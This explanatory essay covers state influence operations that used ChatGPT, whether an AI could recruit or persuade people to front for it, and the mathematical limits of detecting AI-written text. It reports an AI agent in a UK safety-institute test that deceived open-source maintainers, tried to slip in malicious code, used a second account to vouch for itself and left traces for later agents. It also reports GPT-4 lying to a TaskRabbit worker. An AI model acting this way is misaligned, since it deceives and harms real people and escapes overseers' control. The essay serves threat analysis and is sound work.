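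The operators tried the same trick in Ecuador. They claimed to have persuaded schools to hold ceremonies at which people swore loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American military contractor Blackwater. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* (2026) reports that OpenAI found matching stories in the Ecuadorian media and a denial from the education ministry. The campaign also spread a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. In Bolivia, during anti-government protests in May, it circulated another fake in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the authorities were about to cut off La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

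### How far the campaign travelled

OpenAI rated Dark Clark as Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, its first operation at that level. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, devised the scale before the 2020 American election while working at Graphika, according to Estadão's *Quem é o investigador da OpenAI que combate desinformação política*. It measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts and communities where it started:

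- **Category 1:** it stays within one community on one platform.
- **Category 2:** it appears on several platforms, or reaches several communities on one platform, but not both.
- **Category 3:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category 4:** mainstream media outside social media pick it up.
- **Category 5:** a politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it.
- **Category 6:** it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence.

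The scale does not measure belief. A government that denies a rumour, or a fact-checker who debunks it, has to repeat it, and Johnson counts such denials among the signs that Dark Clark had reached a mainstream audience. One prominent reaction can also raise a whole campaign's rating. OpenAI cited public comments by politicians in several countries, and the best documented, the Polish one, resulted from a forged email to schools. The published accounts do not link the Category 5 rating to the SRC's 60 articles, so the most elaborate part of the operation may have contributed little to its reach.

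OpenAI may have a conflict of interest in these ratings, since it is grading campaigns that used its own product. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told Estadão that Nimmo has an incentive to play down the campaigns' impact. A rating of 5 is hardly evidence of playing down impact, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of which events the operators caused.

Such judgements were difficult because the operators lied to their superiors. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. Lautman gives two examples of events they claimed that others had already linked to a different Russian network, Politology: a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. OpenAI checked the operators' claims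 against news stories, fact-checks and official denials, but could not corroborate every claim. Even a match shows only that an event happened. It took the Peruvian outlet's report to show that a school had really held a Bandera event, and without the forged emails, the evidence for the operators' role in it still comes partly from their own claims.

OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities, but it did not attribute the campaign to any Russian agency. The operators had asked about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology grew out of Prigozhin's network. Russia's foreign intelligence service has since taken it over, according to leaked documents published in February 2026 by Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists. The operators' interest could mean that they belonged to Politology, or that they were looking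 for successes to claim as their own.

### A think tank without researchers and reporters who did not exist

About six weeks before the Dark Clark report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a think tank and "expert community" with a street address in Israel and a website registered in February 2025. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Investigators sampled 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. An article on migration by three authors at the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science.

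The institute produced its own index of national sovereignty, which favoured Russia. Some of its country reports seem to have been written by a Slavic speaker and then machine translated. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call an alliance of red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. The operators had ChatGPT write posts promoting the site and told it to remove signs that they were Russian, but they evidently took less care with the site itself.

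OpenAI put this operation at the lower end of Category 3. Its posts drew few views, though Telegram channels connected with it had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in submissions to publications, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. If they believed the institute was real, they were the operation's only intermediaries who knew of a paymaster and did some work for it. The scholars whose work and names the operation took did not know about it, and any of them could disown it after a web search.

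The Iranian operators in OpenAI's October report invented people instead of an institution. The operation, which OpenAI calls Bogus Bylines, used seven fictitious journalists, including an "American freelance writer" called Ervin B. Hoskins, to offer articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, adapt them to different outlets' requirements and draft the emails to editors, according to Acento's *OpenAI detecta red de periodistas falsos* (2026). OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Middle East Monitor, a London-based site with nearly two million Facebook followers, ran at least 21, under four of the seven names.

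The editors gave the articles an audience and their outlets' credibility without knowing who was behind the articles or who had really written them. That credibility explains why OpenAI rated this part of the campaign Category 4. A second part, in which the operators generated comments to post on social media, reached only Category 2. Many of the likes and replies came from the operation's own accounts, and the operators used a misleading calculation to make the results look better in their internal reports. In OpenAI's experience with 30 operations, those that get into real media outlets tend to spread further than those that rely on fake accounts.

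AI made more difference here than in Dark Clark. Linvill told NPR that the polished language helped the articles get published by legitimate outlets, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. But Hoskins was an invented journalist with no past, and an editor could have checked the location information on his social media accounts in a minute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's public transparency information placed his account in Iran, and that X's showed he had connected through an Android app in West Asia.

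Middle East Monitor later took the articles down and began reviewing how it handles submissions, according to VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles*. Attributions can become more definite as outlets repeat them, as claims in a laundering chain do. VOA's headline is more definite than the evidence, because OpenAI could not establish whether the people involved had any connection with the Iranian government, as Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* points out. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи* likewise reported that researchers had attributed Dark Clark to Politology, a link that OpenAI had left open.

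### Invented followers for a real influencer

A front can also try to influence what a real person publishes without employing, instructing or deceiving an editor. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese-linked accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's content criticising the United States. OpenAI thought the tactic was new.

The influencer in such a case supplies an audience and original work without knowing that anyone has singled him out. He sees approving comments and may conclude that his followers want more of the same material. No contract, fee or instruction connects him to the principal, so questioning him or searching his bank account would reveal nothing. Investigators would have to start with the accounts that posted the comments.

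The principal gives up nearly all control in return. It cannot ask for a topic or a date. An influencer who already criticised the United States would probably have continued without the encouragement, and nobody has measured whether it changed anything. OpenAI found that another part of the activity it reported that month, a Chinese campaign exploiting local worries about data centres, did not spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

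### The records that staff leave behind

Investigators could expose the Burke Institute largely by reading its website and searching for its sentences elsewhere. Neither method would have worked on the SRC's original reports. A watermark or a test for machine-written text would also have been useless against an employee who did her own interviews. Hiring people to do original work removes much of the evidence in the content that exposes a cheaper front.

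Recruited people have to be found, paid, given assignments and occasionally dismissed, and someone has to answer when they ask who owns the company. In Tenet's case, this work allegedly produced chat logs, a fake banker's profile and a long series of wire transfers. At the SRC, it produced discussions of wage scales, which the operators typed into a service run by a company that was looking for influence operators.

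Other operators have made the same mistake. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that people running a Chinese network of fake commenters had ChatGPT write a performance review explaining how they had set it up. The network's behaviour on social media closely matched the description. WTOP's *OpenAI descubre una operación global de intimidación china* (2026) reports that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT to keep a diary of a campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad. He described faking a dissident's death with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and OpenAI matched this to false rumours of the man's death that had circulated in 2023. Other tools had generated much of the campaign's public content, so OpenAI might have seen very little of the campaign without the diary.

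These successes are a biased sample because OpenAI can read what people type into ChatGPT, and so it catches fronts whose managers do their paperwork there. A manager who wrote the same reports in an ordinary word processor would leave records that OpenAI could not see. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security policy, made a related point when she told Estadão in 2024 that investigators need practice on opponents who make stupid mistakes before they can catch sophisticated ones. The cases are good evidence that running a staff creates records, but much weaker evidence that investigators usually find those records.

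As far as anyone has established, humans directed the campaigns in all these cases, and some of the most revealing documents existed because a subordinate wanted to impress a boss. An AI running a front for its own purposes might have nobody to report to. But someone would still have had to pay the SRC's researchers, give them assignments and write to them as Mia Clark.

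## Whether an AI could enlist people itself

A current AI system could easily write emails as Mia Clark. Getting people to answer the emails, do the work and keep doing it is harder, and premise 1 depends on it. An AI might pay people, lie to them or convince them that its cause is right. It might also influence people who already come to it for advice or writing help, without having to recruit anyone.

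### Paying people

RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for physical tasks. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes how hiring works. Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search profiles by location and hourly rate, message a worker directly, or post a "bounty", an advertisement with a price and instructions. The worker does the job and sends back proof, typically a photograph. When the agent accepts the proof, the site releases the payment it has been holding.

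Far more people signed up than found work. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents in the site's first days. By 11 March, according to Becher, over 590,000 workers were competing for 11,300 active bounties, and the co-founder Patricia Tani said that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if a different person did each job, more than 98 per cent of the workers had not completed one. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises over 787,000 profiles but gives no count of completed tasks.

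Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February. Many sought several workers, and the 303 together offered 12,049 places. The study's totals conflict, but by any of them workers had filled fewer than 3 per cent of the places. Of the 37 bounties marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The poster gained the follower but never accepted the application or paid.

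It is also hard to tell how many of the posters were AIs. About a third of the 303 bounties reached the site through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 of them with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is too fast for someone typing by hand. Another offered $90 for a 3D modeller to design a shell for a robot, explaining, "I need a body". But a person can write a script that posts 20 advertisements, or tell an agent to ask for a body, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out human operators. Workers had even less information, because the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 bounties, including all those from the software channels.

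The labels were more varied by 31 May, when YeckehZaare (2026) collected 779 task listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. More than half were already marked "cancelled". The site labelled the poster as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 display names. Users or the platform assign these labels, which do not show who designed a task, supervised it or stood to benefit.

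Reporters who followed up individual jobs kept finding people behind the agents. Reece Rogers of Wired offered himself for hire at $5 an hour and heard from no one, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he began applying for jobs, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Becher relays Rogers's impression that human founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own companies.

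Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, drawing on reporting by Futurism, describes an agent that "hired" a content creator in Mexico to return a captured lobster to the sea. Its human operators said it had made most of the decisions, including choosing him from dozens of applicants. However, they supervised it throughout and had to pass on the photographs and videos, which it could not take in directly. The system recorded a payment at the end, but the man said he had received nothing after two days' work.

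Some of this work involved carrying a message. Holding up a sign in public was among the most common jobs, and five of the bounties that Mehta and Deshkumar studied paid for followers or comments on social media, in one case from up to 500 people at $1 each. But a man in Tokyo held a sign saying that an AI had hired him, which disclosed the principal instead of hiding it. RentAHuman advertises its clients as AIs, so it is a poor guide to what people would do for a client they believed was human. Peace Data found its writers on an ordinary freelance marketplace, which the RentAHuman counts do not cover. The counts show that software can post a small job and get dozens of people to apply for it. They don't show whether software can get a person to argue a case for weeks, because none of the jobs involved anything close to that.

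### Deceiving people

The best-known early example of an AI deceiving a worker is from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could get help from a person. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model could not operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions by hand and told it what was on the page. Retellings often leave out this help.

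Three years later an agent went much further without that help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that on 28 July staff discovered that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

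In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It seems to have believed, wrongly, that the project was connected with its test. One of the project's maintainers had to approve the code, so the agent researched them and tried to win their approval. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that quotes AISI's technical paper, reproduces part of the exchange. When someone warned publicly that the submission contained malware, the agent denied it. The agent then used a second account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. It had planned the timing of the second account's post so that it would read as independent feedback. It also emailed the maintainers under invented names. The effort lasted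 about a day and a half.

In information-laundering terms, one operator was smurfing, or using multiple accounts, to build a small Potemkin village in which two accounts vouched for each other. The maintainer was supposed to become an unwitting intermediary by approving the agent's code and passing it on to the project's users, but he refused. Meanwhile, a suspicious member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment built for the purpose.

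The agent itself chose the target and the deception. AISI says nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, which AISI had set. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope, but in others it behaved this way with adequate instructions. AISI also could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. These are good reasons not to treat the incident as evidence of a hidden long-term aim. They matter less to premise 1, which concerns ability, because the agent did invent people, write to strangers while posing as them, and respond when the strangers objected.

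The deception failed partly because other programmers can open a piece of software and see what it does, no matter who recommends it. The civic group's director in the data-centre story would have a harder time checking a consultant's briefing, which might contain no false statements.

People may also be easier to deceive in conversation than they expect. Gausen's talk on AISI's research, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes games in which 16,000 people chatted with a partner who might be an AI. The players had an incentive to keep a secret from the partner if it was an AI. Gausen calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting the secrets but gives no figures. The players were on their guard, which a freelance writer with a new client usually isn't. But giving away a secret in a game takes a moment and risks little, while a recruit has to keep believing the story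 throughout the work.

### Convincing people

People who sincerely believe in a cause may work for it without pay. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of whether an AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

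The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They also included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in these groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect and the AI's lead over it, in points on the 100-point scale.

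| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching may have helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

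Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI posing as a human client or colleague would probably have to accept a similar limit, because nobody types that fast. It would then argue about as well as champion debaters, which is still better than most recruiters.

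In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This decay hardly matters to a campaign that needs one vote next week, but a recruit has to stay convinced for as long as the work lasts. An AI would therefore have to keep talking to its recruits, and the study did not test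 repeated persuasion over months. Its participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, and giving up a few pence in private is a much smaller step than defending a position in public under one's own name.

People have campaigned in public on behalf of a particular AI model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, and the protest helped keep it in ChatGPT for about six more months, until February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement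 can lead its users to oppose its retirement, and who described the attachment itself as a safety concern.

The warning is reasonable, but the posts do not show that GPT-4o had a plan to survive. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, classified 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found many ordinary consumer complaints among the reasons: the replacement was not good enough, the company's decisions were unreasonable, and changes had disrupted how people used a service they relied on. Lai compares the protest with earlier ones such as #SaveTikTok, which no one attributes to TikTok's software. Lai's 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts, so the corpus is narrower than the number of posts suggests.

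People can become attached to a model without the model planning it. In a month-long trial that Gausen describes, researchers varied how strongly models sought a relationship with the user and assigned them to 3,500 people. Participants became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking models, and they sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. The researchers set this trait deliberately, but a company that trains a model to please its users could produce the same attachment by accident.

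The same caution applies to people who adopt a doctrine from a chatbot, as Samadi did when he founded UFAIR to campaign for AI rights. His sincerity is not evidence of what the model was trying to do, if anything. Better evidence, which public posts by the model's supporters cannot supply, would be conversations in which a model raised its own retirement or rights unprompted, urged many users to organise, and pursued the subject when they lost interest.

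### Drafting and advising

An AI that helps people write does not have to find recruits, because people come to it for help. They already have jobs, audiences and reasons to speak. The AI can influence them by choosing which words, facts or arguments to offer, and they send out the result under their own names.

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted both what participants wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

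*Reactive Writers* (2026) examined how this happens. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, so in one sense every argument in the finished text was theirs. But the assistant had selected which ideas they saw, and they could not weigh arguments it never suggested. A writer influenced this way could truthfully say she believed every word. In the terms used here, the AI might direct part of a message even if she retyped all of it. This mechanism is plausible but not proven to be the cause, and the paper's conclusions apply mainly to assistants with a built-in opinion.

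Assistants without an assigned opinion also change how people come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones were AI-assisted. With AI help, the writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged. Writers objected to many of these changes when they learned of them, yet still preferred the AI-assisted text. The researchers trained the AI to distort less, but users then accepted its text less often. A developer that optimises for what users accept could therefore produce an assistant that makes users sound more opinionated than they are.

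Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the writers in this study saw the text, knew about the distortion and chose it anyway. But the distortions were not an attempt to promote a policy, and in the experiments where the assistant took a side, researchers had chosen the side. Neither kind of study shows that a commercial assistant pursues its own aim through its users' writing.

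There is less evidence about advice. The politician misled by her AI assistant is a hypothetical example, and a single experimental session cannot reproduce the long record that led her to trust it. Gausen's month-long trial lasted longer than most, but the findings in the talk are about attachment and well-being rather than decisions people made on a model's advice.

Drafting and advising also give an AI little control over timing. The director of the civic group has to open the assistant, ask about the right subject and use the answer. A bias built into an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could slightly shift many texts, but it would be much less useful for getting one named person to a meeting with a regulator on a particular day.

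### Fake accounts in place of recruits

The most autonomous campaigns reported so far, the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli operations made public in September 2026, relied on fake accounts run by agents rather than on recruiting people. According to the Indian Express, the operators used freely available Chinese models and in most cases had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli ones to private companies. Much of this rests on officials who spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot yet check how little the humans did.

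A campaign that uses fake accounts doesn't have to pay people who might ask who owns the company or give an interview. But fake accounts lack what made the SRC's researchers worth paying, such as a real career and the ability to interview an expert in person. The Iranian accounts attracted followers, but people who follow an account don't necessarily pass on its message.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such swarms of artificial accounts from "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post content that an AI has shaped centrally. Its software simulates a campaign on an invented social network with up to 100,000 agents. One program acts as a manager, reading summaries of the campaign's progress and sending instructions to the accounts that post. This shows that people can program software to manage a campaign. But the audience also consists of AI agents, so changes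 in their simulated beliefs are not evidence about real people. The manager also didn't have to deal with human workers, who might ask for more pay.

### From one request to an organisation

One bounty on RentAHuman offered $10 for a photograph of a glacier. Someone who takes that job fulfils a single request, so it doesn't matter if the client disappears the next day. The consultant in the data-centre story has to be paid several times, get consistent answers to his questions and keep his client's affairs confidential. A secret organisation with dozens of such people needs more money, continuity and discipline.

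An agent can spend money from a digital wallet, but a person normally sets the agent up. None of the cases above involves an agent known to have raised its own budget. The lobster episode suggests that even small payments can go wrong in ways that need a human to fix. An AI with access to a company's accounts might have fewer difficulties, but it would leave entries that the company's staff could read.

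In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found these and used them. This is an early sign that an effort could outlast the agent that started it, without a human manager to hand over the work. This one lasted only from 25 to 28 July, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

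I found discipline the hardest requirement to match with any evidence.

An AI would have to find recruits who were both committed and discreet, and no experiment has tested whether it could. Paid workers complain when they are not paid, and the man who freed the lobster did so publicly. Peace Data's writers spoke to reporters within days. Sincere believers may be more loyal, but people who love a cause usually want to talk about it. The defenders of GPT-4o, for example, posted tens of thousands of messages under a hashtag.

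An AI might avoid much of this by hiring an existing organisation. A lobbying firm has staff and procedures and is used to keeping its clients' business confidential, so an AI that could pose as an ordinary client would need only a budget and a believable identity. Dark Clark's operators kept real researchers working for an employer who did not exist, which shows that a principal can manage people under an invented name. The comparison makes premise 1 plausible for a short engagement like the consultant's. It gives less support for a longer one, because Dark Clark had humans who could notice and correct mistakes, whereas the AISI agent spent a day and a half attacking a project unrelated to its task.

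None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of an AI running a secret organisation of recruited people for its own aims. States or companies were behind the autonomous fake-account campaigns, human operators were behind the RentAHuman jobs that reporters investigated, and the AISI agent was working on a problem that AISI had set. This is only weak evidence that no such organisation exists, because a successful one would probably not appear in an incident report.

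## What the text can reveal after a person has rewritten it

Premise 2 is that what reaches the audience shows no sign of AI authorship, whether the director in the data-centre story rewrites an AI's draft or writes her own speech from a briefing. An investigator without invoices, logs or witnesses would have to rely on the transcript alone.

### How detectors and watermarks work

Statistical detectors look for patterns that are more common in AI text than in human text. The simplest kind uses a language model, the type of program behind a chatbot, to measure how predictable each word in a passage is. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so a predictable passage counts as evidence that an AI wrote it. Other detectors, such as the commercial product Pangram, learn the differences from large collections of labelled examples. Researchers have also begun asking leading chatbots who wrote a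 text.

A watermark is a signal deliberately placed in text for a detector to find. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new word, and the model favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can detect it by counting the green words.

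Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 will be green, and the number will seldom exceed 115 by chance. A watermarked passage with 140 would be unmistakable. If a person then replaced three quarters of the passage, the expected number would fall to about 110, which human writing reaches by chance about one time in eleven. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a test on unedited text in which a detector for this kind of watermark caught 99.8 per cent of AI passages and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human news articles. Watermark detection works only if the model's developer added a watermark.

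### Accuracy before and after editing

Detection now works very well on text written entirely by AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI detector Pangram with general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, although the paper's main claim is that general-purpose models now match the company's detector.

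Error rates this low make a large difference when AI text is rare. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If one essay in 100 comes from an AI, only about 16 per cent of the essays the detector flags will be AI-generated. With the error rates that Desai and colleagues measured, the figure would be about 99 per cent.

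AI-edited text is much harder to detect than AI-generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that three classifiers distinguished human text from AI-generated text with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, but from AI-edited text with only 70 to 93 per cent. The results look worse when investigators allow very few false alarms. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that six detectors, set to wrongly flag one in a thousand human passages, caught between 1 and 59 per cent of the passages in one collection of AI-edited text. None caught more than 8 per cent of the passages in another collection that an AI had polished only very lightly.

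Many detector comparisons use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a new detector separated human drafts from AI-generated texts with an AUROC of 0.935. When an AI had rewritten 60 to 80 per cent of each human draft, the value fell to 0.777.

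In all of these tests, an AI edits a person's draft, whereas premise 2 concerns a person editing an AI's draft. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *IdeaLens* that in existing collections of AI text edited by people, most of the writing is still the AI's. The figures therefore show that mixed authorship makes detectors less reliable, but not how much evidence would remain after a thorough human rewrite.

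Studies disagree widely about how much automated rewriting hinders detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent of AI texts after a further automated rewrite, while Rajendhran and colleagues measured an average drop of only about five percentage points for the detector Pangram. Human editing can also make a detector more likely to classify a text as AI-generated. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found this effect in some detectors when it compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editors had worked on them.

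### The best possible detector

Engineers may improve on these results, but the overlap between the two kinds of writing sets a limit that no detector can pass. Imagine a list of every possible text x, with the probability H(x) that a human source produces it and the probability A(x) that an AI does. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is

TV = ½ Σ |A(x) − H(x)|,

where the sum runs over all the texts. TV also equals the largest possible gap between the share of AI texts that a test flags and the share of human texts that it flags. If the best test there could be flags 70 per cent of AI texts and 10 per cent of human ones, TV is 0.6. TV is 0 when the two sources are identical, and 1 when no text could come from both.

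Sadasivan and colleagues proved that every detector obeys

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

When TV is 0.6, the bound is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.92. When TV is 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. Even when the bound is 0.92, a detector with few false alarms will miss many AI texts. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains that the share of AI texts a detector catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV, so an investigator who accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of human texts will catch at most 61 per cent of AI texts when TV is 0.6, and 11 per cent when it is 0.1.

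Nobody can calculate TV for real speeches, because nobody knows the probabilities. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it for simplified versions of texts by GPT-2, an early language model, and found that it shrank as the model grew. They expected detection to become harder as AI improved, but this has not happened so far for unedited text. A detector that catches 97 per cent of AI texts with almost no false alarms implies a TV of roughly 0.97 or more for the collections that Desai and colleagues used.

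If a person rewrites every text she receives, and her changes depend only on the words in front of her, the rewritten AI and human texts cannot be further apart in TV than the originals were. If some test separated the rewritten texts better than any test could separate the originals, an investigator could have her rewrite an original and apply that test to the result. This procedure would separate the originals better than any test could, which is a contradiction.

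The general rule is the data processing inequality. If X affects Z only through Y, written X → Y → Z, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. X is the source (AI or human), Y is the draft and Z is the rewritten text. Rewriting can only preserve or destroy the draft's evidence about its source.

The inequality does not guarantee that any evidence is lost. A director who changes one sentence leaves nearly all of it in place. The inequality also assumes that she treats every draft alike. If she knew which drafts came from an AI and rewrote only those, heavy rewriting would suggest that a draft came from an AI.

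### Many posts and one speech

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that the bound for a single text is much less discouraging when an investigator has many texts from the same source. Small differences add up across texts, just as enough tosses reveal a slightly biased coin. As long as the total variation distance (TV) is above zero, enough independent samples will bring the best possible detector arbitrarily close to perfect.

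The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance. Ignoring constants, that is about three samples at a TV of 0.6, 100 at 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

Collecting more samples helps against a prolific source. The Iranian operation that invented seven journalists placed almost 100 articles, and a network of automated accounts can produce that many posts in an hour. The director, however, speaks to the regulator only once. Her speech may contain 200 sentences, and Chakraborty and colleagues count sentences as samples, but hers are not independent because they share a speaker, a subject and a line of argument. The paper's formula for dependent samples requires more of them when the dependence is stronger or when more sentences depend on one another.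 In the extreme case, a sentence that she repeats 50 times counts as one sample. If she wrote everything herself in her usual style, the wording may contain no difference to detect, because no number of samples is enough when the total variation distance (TV) is zero.

If an AI recruited ten directors to speak, there would be ten speeches to examine, but an investigator would first have to know that they belonged together. If all ten speakers had followed the same briefing, their speeches would also not be independent of one another, which weakens a test for AI wording. But if ten supposedly independent speakers made the same points in the same order, their speeches would show the structural similarity that Carrasco Rodríguez uses to link articles. That would suggest a common source but not show whether it was an AI.

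### Chatbot words in ordinary speech

With a large enough sample, researchers can find traces of AI even in spontaneous conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 824,634 podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT favours. They used a classifier to exclude scripted speech. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they used the history of other words that had followed a similar path before its release.

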